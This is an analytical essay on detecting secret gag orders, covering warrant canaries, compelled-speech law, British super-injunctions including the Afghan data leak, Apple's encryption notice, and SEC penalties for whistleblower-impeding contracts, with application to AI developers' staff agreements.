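Reddit published its first report on government requests in January 2015. It listed 55 requests and stated that as of 29 January it had "never received a National Security Letter", a FISA order or any other classified request for user information. The next report, published on 31 March 2016, did not contain that statement.

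When users asked about this, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said he had been "advised not to say anything one way or the other". He also said that "even with the canaries, we're treading a fine line" (Meyer, 2016, *How Reddit Strongly Hinted It Received a Secret Surveillance Order*).

Techdirt's *Reddit's Warrant Canary On National Security Letters… Disappears* suggested that Reddit's lawyers might instead have dropped the sentence out of caution. Reddit had joined other companies in a brief supporting Twitter's lawsuit over what it could report, and the brief said the law on such statements was unclear. But the same brief quoted the government's view that nothing prevents a company from reporting that it has received no national security demands. A company that had received none had little to fear from repeating the sentence, so a secret demand is the more likely explanation.

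Schneier (2016), in *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, went too far in stating that Reddit had received a national security letter. Reddit's canary also covered FISA orders and other classified requests, any one of which would have made it false. Separate statements for each kind of demand might not have helped. Just Security's *Bye-Bye Birdie* explains that, under the government's rules, a company that has received one kind of national security demand may not report "zero" for another. Readers also could not tell when the demand had arrived, because 14 months had passed between Reddit's reports.

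Schneier, a security expert, asked what anyone could do with the information. A demand might affect one user or millions, and nobody outside knew whether Reddit was fighting it. Just Security agreed that users had no reason to leave the site, but replied that without the canary nobody would have known to ask these questions. This benefit is real but small, and Reddit could provide it only once, because a company that has stopped saying "never" has no similar way to warn readers about a second demand.

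### False alarms

In 2015 EFF and four partners, including New York University's law school, started Canary Watch, a public list of canaries that they monitored for changes. It began with 11 and had almost 70 a year later. Some companies renewed their canaries days or weeks late, and others never did. Some canaries changed slightly in wording, moved to new addresses, or disappeared and later came back unchanged. Their formats ranged from signed text to images, which made automatic monitoring difficult. These problems caused many false alarms.

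The project's clearest signal came from Pinterest, an image-sharing site. From July 2013, Pinterest reported "National Security: 0" every quarter. In 2015 it switched to reporting a range of 0–249 every six months, the format the law allows for companies that have received a national security demand. Pinterest had no obvious reason to change both the figure and the schedule unless it had received such a demand.

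Apple's canary was less informative. In September 2014 Apple stopped stating that it had received no orders under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the government used to collect phone records in bulk. In *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design*, Wexler (2014) thinks this was probably a false alarm caused by a change in the format of Apple's reports.

The formula for silent people shows that a missed canary renewal is stronger evidence of a secret demand when services usually renew on time. Suppose that 2% of services receive a secret demand in a given quarter and that all of these services let their canaries lapse. If one in ten of the other services also misses the deadline, about 17% of missed renewals come from services that received a secret demand. If one in a hundred misses it, about 67% do.

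Canary Watch closed in 2016, soon after Reddit's canary disappeared. Its organisers said that no court order or government request had made them stop. They said the project had achieved its goals and that internet users could now monitor canaries themselves. That last claim seems too optimistic, because most canaries don't have the millions of readers that Reddit has. A later plan to standardise and automate canaries, NLnet's *Canarytail*, received a grant but did not go ahead as intended.

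### Riseup's broad canary

Riseup's present design is a response to an earlier failure. Its old canary was due for renewal "approximately once per quarter". Riseup renewed it on 16 August 2016 and then missed the next renewal. The canary was not clearly late, because earlier gaps between renewals had ranged from two months to more than four, as The Intercept (2016) pointed out. But by late November users were speculating that the government had taken control of the service, and some found hidden messages in its tweets. A member of the collective agreed that "we should have a specific date".

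The same person said that Riseup had never received a national security letter, a FISA order or any other national security order, but would not say whether it had received any request for user data since August. Three months later, Riseup (2017) disclosed that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, which explained both answers. One warrant concerned the contact address of a ring that extorted money by threatening to overload websites, and the other an account used for ransomware. A gag order had forbidden Riseup to reveal that the warrants existed.

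The users had correctly detected a gag but badly misjudged what it meant. Riseup concluded that its statement had been too broad, because any of several minor events could stop Riseup from renewing it. The new canary covers only serious threats to the whole system and no longer mentions gag orders. Riseup could now receive the same two warrants and still renew its canary on time. This spares users unnecessary panic, but the canary no longer reveals existence gags.

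### The Ethereum Foundation

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, had an even broader canary. Protos' *Ethereum Foundation ditches ‘warrant canary’* quotes the foundation's statement that no agency anywhere in the world had ever contacted it "in a way which requires that contact not to be disclosed". That wording covered informal letters as well as warrants.

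The foundation removed the text from its website on 26 February 2024. The site's code is public, and a developer explained in a note on the change that the foundation had received a "voluntary enquiry from a state authority" that included a requirement for confidentiality. Readers of the note therefore did not have to infer the enquiry from the canary's removal. Blockworks' *Ethereum Foundation removes warrant canary after ‘voluntary enquiry from a state authority’* reports that the change still went unnoticed for weeks. News sites picked it up on 20 March, when The Block's *Ethereum Foundation has received a confidential inquiry from a state authority* (2024) reported it.

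Nobody named the authority, but that week Roberts (2024) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had sent subpoenas to American companies about their dealings with the foundation. Those subpoenas went to other companies and don't show who wrote to the foundation, though their timing made the Commission an obvious suspect.

### Can a government compel a lie?

Companies that publish canaries rely on the difference between forbidding speech and forcing it. The First Amendment limits both, and American courts have rarely allowed the government to force people to speak. EFF gives the example of New Hampshire, which could not require drivers to display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on their license plates. The main exceptions are consumer warnings, such as those on cigarette packets, and courts have tended to require that these be true. The government may therefore be unable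 to make a company keep publishing "we have received no letters" once that is false, even if it can order the company to keep quiet about a letter.

In a 2011 case quoted by Just Security, Judge Robert Sack suggested that the Constitution may limit compelled speech more strictly than compelled silence. He doubted that Galileo's dispute with the Church would be as infamous if the Church had only forbidden him to say that the earth moves, instead of forcing him to say that the sun goes around it.

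Wexler, then a law student at Yale, argued that a forced canary should have to pass strict scrutiny. Courts already apply this test when the government forces people to make true statements for the sake of their message, at least outside advertising and commerce, so she argued that they should apply it to false ones too. She thought the government might fail the test because it had the less drastic option of letting the company replace "zero" with a band such as 0–249, as it already did for other companies.

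She recognised two weaknesses in this argument. The government could reply that switching to a band would reveal the first demand. And a court that had accepted the gag as constitutional might not object to a false canary that kept the gag effective. The second weakness has become more serious since 2014, because the Ninth Circuit has upheld the gag under strict scrutiny. A company would now have to show that forcing a lie is less narrowly tailored than forcing silence. It could plausibly do so, because the law now includes the bands as a less drastic option.

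Publishing a canary also helps a company answer the Ninth Circuit's point that recipients did not intend to speak, because the company was already speaking before it received any letter.

The main objection is that removing a canary is itself a disclosure. If a company has told readers what its silence will mean, falling silent informs them of the letter, which the gag forbids. Moxie Marlinspike, co-creator of the messaging app Signal, wrote that every lawyer he had consulted expected that removing a canary, or choosing not to update it, would have the same legal consequences as announcing the demand. Schneier called canaries a "high-school trick" that would not fool a judge.

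This objection is strong against a company that deletes its canary the day a letter arrives. But if the government could punish every way of ending a canary, the company could obey only by lying, and a court would have to decide whether the Constitution lets the government compel that lie. Pinterest's approach may avoid the problem. The law permits a company that has received nothing to say so, and it permits a company under a gag to publish a band. A company that moves from zero to a band in its next scheduled report has therefore apparently made only lawful statements, even though readers can infer that it has received a demand.

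No court appears to have decided the question. Twitter's lawsuit came closest, but it concerned a ban on publishing true figures, not an order to publish false ones. Judge Bress's 2023 opinion in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* would still help the government, because it accepted an FBI official's explanation that revealing whether a company had received a particular kind of demand could show adversaries which services were safe to use.

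EFF advises a company with a canary to ask a court for permission to stop publishing it, and to leave a few months between the end of each reporting period and the report so the court has time to rule. Just Security warned that such a case could produce bad law, because the government would probably fight only when it had a good reason for secrecy, and the company would not see the evidence. The government also has a reason to avoid a fight, since prosecuting a company for removing a canary would confirm that the company had received a demand.

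### Australia's ban on saying no

Australia can stop some canaries without forcing anyone to lie. Its police and intelligence agencies need a "journalist information warrant" before they can search phone and internet records to identify a journalist's source. Under section 182A of the Telecommunications (Interception and Access) Act, published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2026), anyone who discloses information about the "existence or nonexistence" of such a warrant can go to prison for two years. The Act makes exceptions for purposes such as enforcing the criminal law and reporting to the intelligence watchdog, but not for telling the public.

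A ban on disclosing a warrant's "nonexistence" prevents a company from publishing a canary in the first place. An American phone company that has received no letters can say so, which makes its later silence informative. An Australian phone company commits an offence if it discloses that there is no warrant for a particular journalist's records, so companies stay silent whether or not they have received one. In the formula, s, the chance that a free person speaks, falls to zero, and an outsider can learn nothing from silence.

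The Act uses the same wording for the authorisations that let agencies obtain ordinary phone and internet records, apart from those for finding missing people. It does not ban canaries about every kind of secret demand. The journalists most affected could not publish a reliable canary anyway, because agencies do not tell them about the warrants. MEAA (2017), the Australian journalists' union, complained that a journalist can never challenge such a warrant.

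### Why private contracts are different

The constitutional argument barely helps someone bound by a private contract, because the First Amendment does not restrict employers. A former employee would also have difficulty arguing that the First Amendment applies because the judge who enforces her contract is part of the government. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court let a source sue newspapers that had broken a promise not to name him, because the law on keeping promises applies to everyone and does not single out speech.

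The FBI can't gag a company before sending it a letter, so the company has time to start a canary. An employer, however, can put a gag in the contract that a new employee signs before her first day. It can also copy Australia's rule and forbid her to say whether or not she has signed any confidential agreement. A court would have to decide whether letting a canary lapse breaks an FBI gag, but an employer can settle the point in the contract by defining disclosure to include hints and omissions.

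A contract that required someone to keep publishing a false canary would be harder to enforce. The public policy defence would be strong, because a judge who enforced the contract would be ordering the signer to deceive job applicants or investors. But if her employer controls her equity, she might keep publishing the statement to avoid losing her shares, even without a court order.

### A canary for AI developers' staff

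Employees of an AI developer who have not signed an agreement that forbids disclosing its own existence could still start a canary, if their contracts allow it. Each would publish a dated statement under her own name that she has signed no such agreement, and renew it every quarter, including after she left. This differs from the roll call of former OpenAI staff, which asked people to speak up only after the company had presented its exit agreement. If someone has renewed her statement eight times and stops in the month she resigns, her silence is much more informative than that of someone who never made one.

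A canary that said "I have signed no agreement whose existence I must hide" might have failed at OpenAI. On a literal reading of the exit agreement, a signer could have kept renewing that statement while hiding her promise never to criticise the company. A better version would be "I have not promised to avoid criticising my employer, and no agreement stops me from saying whether I have", which nobody who had signed OpenAI's release could truthfully repeat.

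A lawyer drafting contracts for the company could respond in several ways:

| What the drafter does | Effect on the canary | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the gag in every new employment contract | New staff can never start one | Compare new staff with older colleagues who can |
| Forbids staff to say whether they have signed anything | Free and bound people are both silent | Ask for an exception before signing |
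| Hides a promise but not the agreement that contains it | The statement may stay literally true | Name the promise in the statement |
| Gives everyone a harmless secret agreement | All the canaries lapse at once | Limit the statement to promises about criticism |
| Requires signers to keep renewing the statement | Some statements become false | Challenge the clause as contrary to public policy |

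The ban on saying anything either way is probably the most effective of these, since it is simple to write and requires no lie. It is also the easiest to spot in advance, because staff would see an odd clause in their contracts while still free to complain about it.

Forgetfulness would be a bigger problem than clever drafting in most quarterly renewals. Suppose 200 employees publish statements, three sign a gag and ten others forget to renew. Only three of the 13 missing statements, or 23%, would then indicate a gag. If an outside monitor sends reminders and nine of the ten forgetful people renew, three of the four statements still missing would indicate a gag. Canary Watch could do little of this monitoring for 70 companies with different formats and schedules, but staff at one company could agree on the same wording and dates.

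Few employees may want to publish such a statement, since it could look like a threat to criticise the company. The company could avoid this by publishing its own canary, a quarterly statement that no current or former worker is under an agreement they may not disclose. The company knows what it has asked people to sign, so one statement would cover everyone. It would first have to release anyone already bound, and get the consent of anyone with a mutual secrecy agreement like Neel Nanda's. A false statement would be risky, because any signer with a copy of their contract could disprove it.

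## Secret court orders and government notices in Britain

In Britain a judge can impose an existence gag on people who have signed nothing, and a minister can impose one on a company.

### Counting super-injunctions

A court order of this kind is called a super-injunction. In 2011 the Committee on Super-Injunctions, a group of judges and media lawyers chaired by Lord Neuberger, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, defined it as an interim (temporary) injunction that forbids a person to publish information about the applicant that the applicant says is confidential or private. It also forbids that person to tell anyone that the order and the court case exist.

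The second part also makes such orders hard to count. The committee knew of only two since January 2010 that protected private or confidential information. An appeal court had set one aside, and the other had lasted seven days. But the courts kept no specific records, and when a journalist asked Neuberger for the total since 2000, he would not give a precise number, as Townend (2011) reports in *How many super injunctions and anonymous privacy injunctions are there?* The committee's count also left out a 2010 order that protected lives rather than privacy. It reportedly prevented news coverage of the efforts to free Paul and Rachel Chandler, who were hostages of Somali pirates. A judge who looked for details of the order in 2023 found that they apparently survived only in a BBC News report.

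The committee recommended annual statistics. RPC's *MoJ publishes first statistics on privacy injunctions* describes the first set, which covered August to December 2011. The figures included only privacy cases at the Royal Courts of Justice in London, and each judge decided whether to count a case.

### Trafigura

The oil trader Trafigura had obtained one of the orders that led to the committee's creation. The order stopped the Guardian from publishing a draft expert report from a lawsuit over toxic waste dumped in the Ivory Coast. In autumn 2009 a member of the House of Commons culture committee tabled parliamentary questions about the injunction, according to Counsel's *Super-injunctions*. No court could have prevented this, because the Bill of Rights of 1689 protects freedom of speech in Parliament.

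Newspapers that wanted to repeat the questions had less protection. They could safely reprint Hansard, the official record of Parliament, and were usually protected if they summarised it in good faith. But no court had decided whether a summary written to defeat an injunction could be in good faith. Neuberger called the law on this "astonishingly unclear", as Townend records in *Master of the Rolls’ super injunction report, definitions, uncertainties and procedural recommendations*.

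### The Afghan data leak

An MP can use this privilege only if she has heard of the order. In 2023, the Ministry of Defence obtained an order that most of Parliament apparently knew nothing about.

In early 2022 someone working for the government mistakenly released a dataset with more than 33,000 records of Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, generally because they had worked with the British before the Taliban returned to power. The Ministry of Defence found out in August 2023, after an anonymous user posted part of it to a Facebook group with about 1,300 members. Within eight days, journalists from the Daily Mail and from Global, which owns the podcast The News Agents, had contacted the ministry about the leak. They agreed not to publish.

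The ministry still wanted an injunction that it could serve on anyone else who found out. It asked for an ordinary one, but on 1 September 2023 Mr Justice Robin Knowles granted a super-injunction against the whole world. The order prohibited disclosure of the leak and of the order itself, and it bound everyone who knew of it. Mr Justice Chamberlain, who took over the case that autumn, believed it was the first of its kind. The ministry eventually served it on seven media organisations, according to 11KBW (2025), the chambers of one of the ministry's lawyers. The ministry had expected to need about four months to protect the people on the list, but the order lasted more than 22 months.

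### What the secrecy cost

At first nobody opposed the order, since the only outsiders who knew of it had agreed to stay silent. Chamberlain therefore had the Attorney General appoint a lawyer to argue the other side. In his first judgment, published in 2025 as *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown*, Chamberlain wrote that ministers were making decisions in a "scrutiny vacuum". The order did not bind Parliament, but MPs "cannot ask questions about something they do not know about". ICLR's *Comments on the MOD Afghan data leak superinjunction case* notes that neither the parliamentary defence committee nor the intelligence committee was told.

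Secrecy kept voters from debating how many people the government would relocate and how much it would spend. In December 2023 ministers agreed to offer relocation to about 200 prominent people and their dependants, and recorded that this group would not need to be housed in hotels, a practice the government had promised to end. Chamberlain observed that one might infer that the aim of avoiding hotels had influenced the number. By March 2024 ministers had raised the limit to 2,300 people, or 11,500 with their immediate families. With others already eligible, about 20,000 people might come, at a cost of several billion pounds.

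Several media organisations joined the case as defendants, and their reporters' knowledge of Afghanistan helped Chamberlain test the ministry's claims. But the organisations could use that knowledge only in private hearings, and they could not publish anything that might have prompted other witnesses to come forward.

The people with the most at stake were about 80,000 Afghans, including relatives, whom the government did not plan to relocate. In *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Entertainment Limited*, a judgment written in May 2024, Chamberlain (2025) pointed out that they were deciding whether to marry, have children or move house without knowing of a lethal risk. They could not go into hiding or press the government for help. Even a law firm with more than 600 potential claimants, who knew only that there had been some kind of data breach, had to ask the court to clarify the injunction.

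### The case that it saved lives

The ministry argued that the Taliban did not know about the leak, that publicity would lead them to find the dataset, and that they would then use it to kill people. If all three claims were true, each month of secrecy gave more people time to escape. In February 2024 Chamberlain accepted that the order might already have protected hundreds who had left, and might save about 4,000 who were waiting to leave.

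Three months later Chamberlain decided to end the order. He now thought there was a significant possibility that the Taliban already knew. One person had warned five applicants in Afghanistan, who were thought likely to have alerted at least 65 families through a telephone tree. If the Taliban already had the list, secrecy was only keeping their targets from taking precautions. If they did not, they would very probably get it within a few years, and the 80,000 would still have had no warning. He allowed 21 days for warnings and an appeal before the order was to lapse.

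The Court of Appeal restored the order. In the appeal judgment of the same name, Vos, Singh and Warby (2025) reasoned that ending it would turn a possible danger into "a virtual certainty". They added that a public campaign for more help could begin only after the publicity had put people at risk. This is a good answer to the hope that Parliament would force ministers to do more, but a weaker one to the argument about warnings, which the government could have sent privately during the 21 days. The ministry replied that it could not warn so many people without alerting the Taliban.

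The judges also disagreed about the ban on revealing that the order existed. Chamberlain would have lifted it even if he had kept the leak secret, so that the public could at least debate the government's use of such orders. The ministry's witness agreed that lifting the ban was unlikely to increase the danger if nobody mentioned Afghanistan, but put the chance at 25 to 35%. The appeal judges thought that risk too high with lives at stake, because a hostile observer might combine the news with other clues. A government lawyer had already said in open court, in a case about Afghan relocation, that an order made elsewhere prevented her from disclosing something.

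The witness confirmed that that percentage was simply the word "unlikely" expressed as a number. The appeal judges nonetheless described the risk as "calculated".

### How the order ended

Chamberlain continued to review the order, but it ended because the government's own assessment changed. John Healey, defence secretary in the government elected in 2024, commissioned a review from Paul Rimmer, a retired civil servant. Rimmer concluded that the dataset was unlikely to add much to anyone's danger, because so much other information was already available. He also thought the Taliban were unlikely to target people just for being on the list. According to the press summary of the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025), these findings "fundamentally undermine" the evidence for secrecy. Chamberlain lifted the order at noon on 15 July 2025.

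By then no party, including the ministry, was arguing for the order to stay. Some Afghans with related cases had special advocates, lawyers who may see secret evidence but may not discuss it with their clients. The advocates asked the judge to let the clients' ordinary lawyers learn of the leak before the order ended, in case they wanted to object. In a ruling of 7 July, *Ministry of Defence v Global Media and Others* (2025), Chamberlain refused because telling them risked a disorderly leak and would have caused a long delay. The government had meanwhile decided to close the relocation route it had created in secret. The people the order was meant to protect learned of it only shortly before it ended.

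Rimmer's review does not prove that secrecy was pointless in 2023, because he assessed the danger almost two years later, and everyone had agreed that the dataset would become less useful with time. But the case depended on a government prediction that only a few lawyers and journalists could test, and only in private. Chamberlain left others to consider whether courts should give such predictions so much weight.

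A narrower injunction still protects the Afghans. The current version, the High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Limited and others* (2026), forbids anyone from publishing personal data from the dataset without consent. The court posted the order on the judiciary's website, so its existence is public.

### The notice to Apple

Ministers can also impose secrecy without asking a judge for an injunction. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can send a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to change its services so the authorities can use their surveillance powers. Unlike an American national security letter, which only covers records a company already holds, a British notice can affect the product itself. The company must keep the notice secret. According to The Record, Apple could not even cite one as its reason for withdrawing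 a feature.

On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice in January requiring it to be able to provide access to fully encrypted material. The newspaper's sources included a former White House security adviser and a consultant who advised the United States on encryption, whom the British ban on disclosure may not have covered. The newspaper predicted that Apple would stop offering encrypted storage in Britain rather than break its promises to users.

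Apple soon withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users. This optional feature encrypts iCloud backups so that Apple itself cannot read them. Apple gave no legal reason but stressed that it had "never built a backdoor or master key".

The withdrawal was strong evidence of a secret demand. The Post had predicted it, and Apple still offered the feature in other countries, so a technical fault or lack of interest would not explain the change well. But users could not tell from the change alone which law was responsible or whether the demand reached beyond Britain. They had evidence of a demand only because Apple chose to withdraw the feature. A company that complied could leave its product looking the same, so an unchanged product is little evidence that no notice exists.

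### The tribunal and the bare details

Apple took its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The Home Secretary asked the tribunal to hide even the "bare details", meaning the fact of the claim and the names of the parties. She then asked it not to list the hearing publicly.

The tribunal ruled on the second request first and refused it. On 10 March it published a notice that gave the date, the case number and the judges' names but did not name the parties. The Financial Times had already reported that Apple was suing and that a hearing might take place that month, so readers could guess which case this was. Eleven media organisations, three campaign groups and five members of the US Congress wrote to the tribunal to argue for openness.

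In their judgment of 7 April, *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), Singh and Johnson rejected the request to hide the bare details as well. They relied on open justice, the principle that courts work in public and name the parties unless secrecy is strictly necessary. Singh, who had also sat in the Afghan appeal, and Johnson had to accept the minister's view of national security unless it was irrational or legally flawed, but they still did not accept that publishing the bare details would do any harm. Their full reasons are secret, but the worldwide press coverage probably mattered. President Trump had discussed the dispute in a published interview. In the Afghan case, the press had reported nothing, and the fear was that disclosure would get people killed.

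Singh and Johnson neither confirmed nor denied that Apple had received a notice. The tribunal later told the government to agree "assumed facts" with Apple. Lawyers could then argue in public about what the law would require if those facts were true, and the tribunal could hear the case without deciding whether Apple had received a notice.

That hearing never took place for Apple. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the government had withdrawn the first notice and issued another aimed at British users, and Apple's claim was dismissed soon afterwards, according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. CyberInsider reports that Apple filed a new complaint in July 2026. Outsiders learned of it because the tribunal notified Privacy International and Liberty (2026), two campaign groups with their own case about the same power. Without that case, the second complaint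 might have stayed unknown much longer.

### Which routes work for a private contract

An MP could use parliamentary privilege to expose a secret contract as easily as a secret injunction. In 2025 the European Court of Human Rights left this privilege intact after Lord Hain made a statement in Parliament despite an injunction, though it encouraged Britain to review the rules periodically, according to Wiggin's *Media law update 2025*. Neuberger's committee noted that privilege does not generally cover what a constituent tells her MP, so a signer might break her contract just by telling her MP about it. Formal evidence to a parliamentary committee, which Zelda Perkins gave about her settlement with Weinstein, is better protected.

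Leaks work better against contracts than against super-injunctions. Vox had not signed OpenAI's exit agreement, so it broke no promise by publishing the documents. An injunction against the world also binds any journalist who receives the leak and knows of the order, and she can go to prison for disobeying it. This helps explain why no news organisation mentioned the Afghan order for 22 months, although several knew of it.

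Private contracts get no regular reviews like Chamberlain's, so no judge considers whether a clause is still needed unless someone sues. An expiry date would be a partial substitute. An existence gag could lapse after a year, for example, unless the company gave the signer written reasons for extending it. The Afghan case suggests that requiring reasons would not be enough and that a fixed final date would be safer, because the judge repeatedly demanded reasons and still had to wait for the government to change its mind.

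Outsiders could compare Britain, where Apple's feature was missing, with countries where Apple had changed nothing. The closest equivalent for contracts is to compare how people behave under different terms. At Google DeepMind, outsiders could compare how often staff on the older London contracts criticise Google with how often newer colleagues do, although newer staff may have other reasons to be cautious. But they would first have to know that the terms differ, so the comparison would rarely reveal a hidden clause, though it could measure the effect of a known one.

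## Regulators who read the contracts

A regulator can order a company to hand over its contracts, so it doesn't have to infer the terms from how former staff behave. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has penalised companies over the wording of secrecy clauses since 2015, and at least one of those clauses forbade disclosure of its own existence.

### Why wording alone can break the rule

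The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created a programme that pays people who report violations of securities law. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they receive 10 to 30% of the money collected. To protect the programme, the SEC adopted Rule 21F-17, which took effect in August 2011. It forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible violation, including enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

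The SEC considers it a violation just to put a clause in a contract that could keep signers silent. It has penalised companies for such clauses while acknowledging that it knew of no case in which they had enforced the clause or a signer had stayed silent because of it.

The best reason for regulators to read the contracts themselves is that a successful clause leaves no evidence that it silenced anyone. If an accountant decides not to report a fraud because of her contract, the company has no breach to punish and the SEC never hears from her. If the agency had to prove that she would otherwise have reported the fraud, it could act only against clauses that people had already disobeyed.

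Every company so far has settled, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026), so no court has decided whether such wording really impedes anyone. A company that went to court could argue that enforcing and threatening are both done to a particular person, whereas a clause may never be read. The SEC could reply that enforcing and threatening are only examples of "any action". The SEC's reading seems the better one, but a company that can settle cheaply has little reason to litigate.

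The rule does not protect only employees of listed companies. Ceresney, June and Riewe note in *Settled Actions Reiterate SEC's Broad Interpretation of Rule 21F-17(a) Whistleblower Impediments* that the SEC has applied it to consultants and customers, and in September 2023 to a privately held company. An AI developer therefore cannot avoid the rule by staying private. But the rule covers only reports of possible securities law violations. A researcher who thinks a model is dangerous would need to connect the concern to investors, for example by reporting that the company told them it had run a safety test that it had actually skipped.

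A clause that breaks the rule may itself violate securities law. So a signer who knows of no fraud should still be able to send the SEC her contract, even if the contract forbids her to admit that it exists.

### KBR's interview form

KBR, an engineering company in Houston, was the largest American contractor in Iraq and Afghanistan. When its staff reported suspected misconduct, company investigators had witnesses sign a form before interviewing them. The form forbade them to discuss "any particulars regarding this interview", or its subject, without permission from the law department. Witnesses who did so could be fired.

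The form did not expressly forbid employees from disclosing its existence. But signing it was part of the interview, so a cautious employee would probably have thought she could not mention the form either.

KBR's secrecy statements came to light through sworn testimony in a lawsuit. Harry Barko, a former employee, had sued KBR and its former parent Halliburton in 2005, claiming that they inflated the cost of laundry and other services on military bases. The companies denied it. On 5 February 2014 his lawyers questioned KBR attorney Christopher Heinrich, who testified that the company had used the forms "for years" and that employees needed the general counsel's approval to discuss what they had reported. Higham (2014), in *Lawsuit brings to light secrecy statements required by KBR*, reported that Barko's lawyers complained to the SEC and the Justice Department two weeks later.

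KBR argued that the signed forms were privileged communications between its lawyers and its staff. Judge James Gwin disagreed, because the company had collected them under a general corporate policy, and ordered KBR to hand them over. KBR then asked him to seal the ruling, as Higham recounts in *SEC has opened investigation into KBR, whistleblower's lawyer says*. Cummings and Tierney, two senior Democrats in the House of Representatives, wrote to the company to ask for all its policies on confidentiality agreements in internal investigations (*Cummings and Tierney Request Documents from KBR*, 2014). Because their party was in the minority, they could not compel KBR to produce the documents.

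The SEC settled the case in April 2015 for $130,000. KBR's chief executive, Stuart Bradie, said in a company statement that KBR had never enforced the form or stopped anyone from reporting. That may well be true, but KBR would have had no reason to enforce the form against employees who obeyed it. Another KBR executive had defended the form as a way to protect internal investigations and keep unfounded complaints from circulating. Those aims could justify asking witnesses not to compare stories during an investigation, but not requiring them to get permission before they talk to the government.

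Besides changing the form, the settlement set out in the SEC's *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) required the company to make reasonable efforts to contact American employees who had signed since August 2011, send them the order, and explain that they needed no permission to approach any government agency or Congress. The company then had to certify in writing that it had done this and provide evidence. When the SEC (2015) announced the case, the head of its whistleblower office urged other employers to amend their "existing and historical agreements" as well.

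### JPMorgan's confidential releases

From March 2020 to July 2023, JPMorgan's securities business regularly asked customers to sign a release when it gave them a credit or settlement worth more than $1,000. The release required them to keep secret everything about their account, including "the existence or terms of this Agreement". At least 362 customers signed, for sums from about $1,000 to $165,000.

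The release let customers answer questions from the SEC but not contact it first. This exception was nearly useless because the SEC would have had to know which customers to question, and the clause forbade them to tell anyone that there was something to ask about. JPMorgan did report some of the disputes to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, but the SEC (2024) held that this did not mitigate the effect of the clause. A company's report may also leave out what the customer would have said.

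JPMorgan agreed to pay $18 million over a clause in its settlements with customers. In the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024), the agency's enforcement director said the firm had made customers choose between a settlement and their right to report. The SEC has not disclosed whether it found the clause through a tip, a routine examination or FINRA's files.

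After the SEC's staff objected, JPMorgan rewrote the release and notified the customers who had received it that they could talk to any government or regulatory authority about their accounts and the release. But the notices, as the SEC describes them, did not free customers to tell a friend with the same broker that they had signed the release. Outsiders learned about the secrecy clause because the SEC printed it in a public order, along with the number of people who had signed.

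### What a bad clause costs

In September 2024 the SEC settled with seven companies at once over clauses in their employee contracts. Most of the clauses expressly allowed employees to report to the government but required them to give up any award for doing so. The SEC treated this requirement as an obstacle to reporting.

At Acadia Healthcare, 98 agreements contained such a waiver. Another 56 went further and made the employee promise not to file complaints with any agency about past events. They typically also made her declare that she had never filed one, so an employee who had already gone to the SEC in secret had to either sign a false statement or refuse and give her employer a strong hint that she had complained. The SEC's *In the Matter of Acadia Healthcare Company, Inc* (2024) records that the company made reasonable efforts to notify the people affected.

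Acadia's penalty of $1,386,000 is exactly $9,000 for each of the 154 agreements. FX News Group's *SEC fines seven cos more than $3M in total* lists the penalties for the other six companies, five of which are exact multiples of $9,750. TransUnion, a credit agency, paid $312,000, which is 32 times $9,750. The SEC apparently charged by the agreement, as Ceresney and colleagues also suspected, so an outsider can use the penalty to estimate how many people signed.

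| Company and year | Agreements or signers | Penalty | Penalty for each | Notice to signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, 2015 | Number not published | $130,000 | Unknown | Yes, with proof to the SEC |
| JPMorgan, 2024 | At least 362 | $18 million | Up to about $50,000 | Yes |
| Acadia, 2024 | 154 | $1,386,000 | $9,000 | Yes |
| Foot Locker, 2026 | About 148 | $148,000 | $1,000 | None ordered |

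The last row comes from the only case the SEC is known to have brought under its current chairman, Paul Atkins. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) reports that it was the first settlement of this kind since January 2025. Foot Locker, a shoe retailer, had required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards to get severance pay. Troutman sees the case as proof of continuity between administrations. Debevoise is more cautious and expects the agency to be less active but still pursue clear violations. The record supports Debevoise's view, since this is the only known case in about 16 months and the penalty per agreement was a ninth of Acadia's.

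Small penalties also weaken the incentive to report a clause. A tipster gets an award only if the penalties exceed $1 million. A company passes that threshold with 112 signers at the Acadia rate of $9,000 an agreement, but only with more than 1,000 signers at the Foot Locker rate of $1,000. If 500 people had signed an AI developer's unlawful exit agreement, the person who reported it would get at least $450,000 of a $4.5 million penalty at the Acadia rate, but nothing at the Foot Locker rate, because the penalty would be only $500,000.

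The SEC's own settlements had long barred companies from publicly denying its findings, though companies did not have to admit them. The SEC dropped this policy four days before the Foot Locker order. The restriction was never secret, since the public orders included the standard phrase "without admitting or denying," which let readers interpret a company's silence.

### The complaint about OpenAI

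In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements made employees give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also objected that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reports to the SEC.

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower laws for decades, then wrote to Sam Altman to ask about the agreements. OpenAI said publicly that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

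That answer did not settle whether the earlier contracts were lawful. The leaked exit agreement preserved a signer's right to give information to government agencies, which helps OpenAI against the claim about consent, at least for that document. But the company also used other agreements, and permission to report would not have excused a waiver of awards. Acadia and Foot Locker both paid penalties over contracts that gave such permission.

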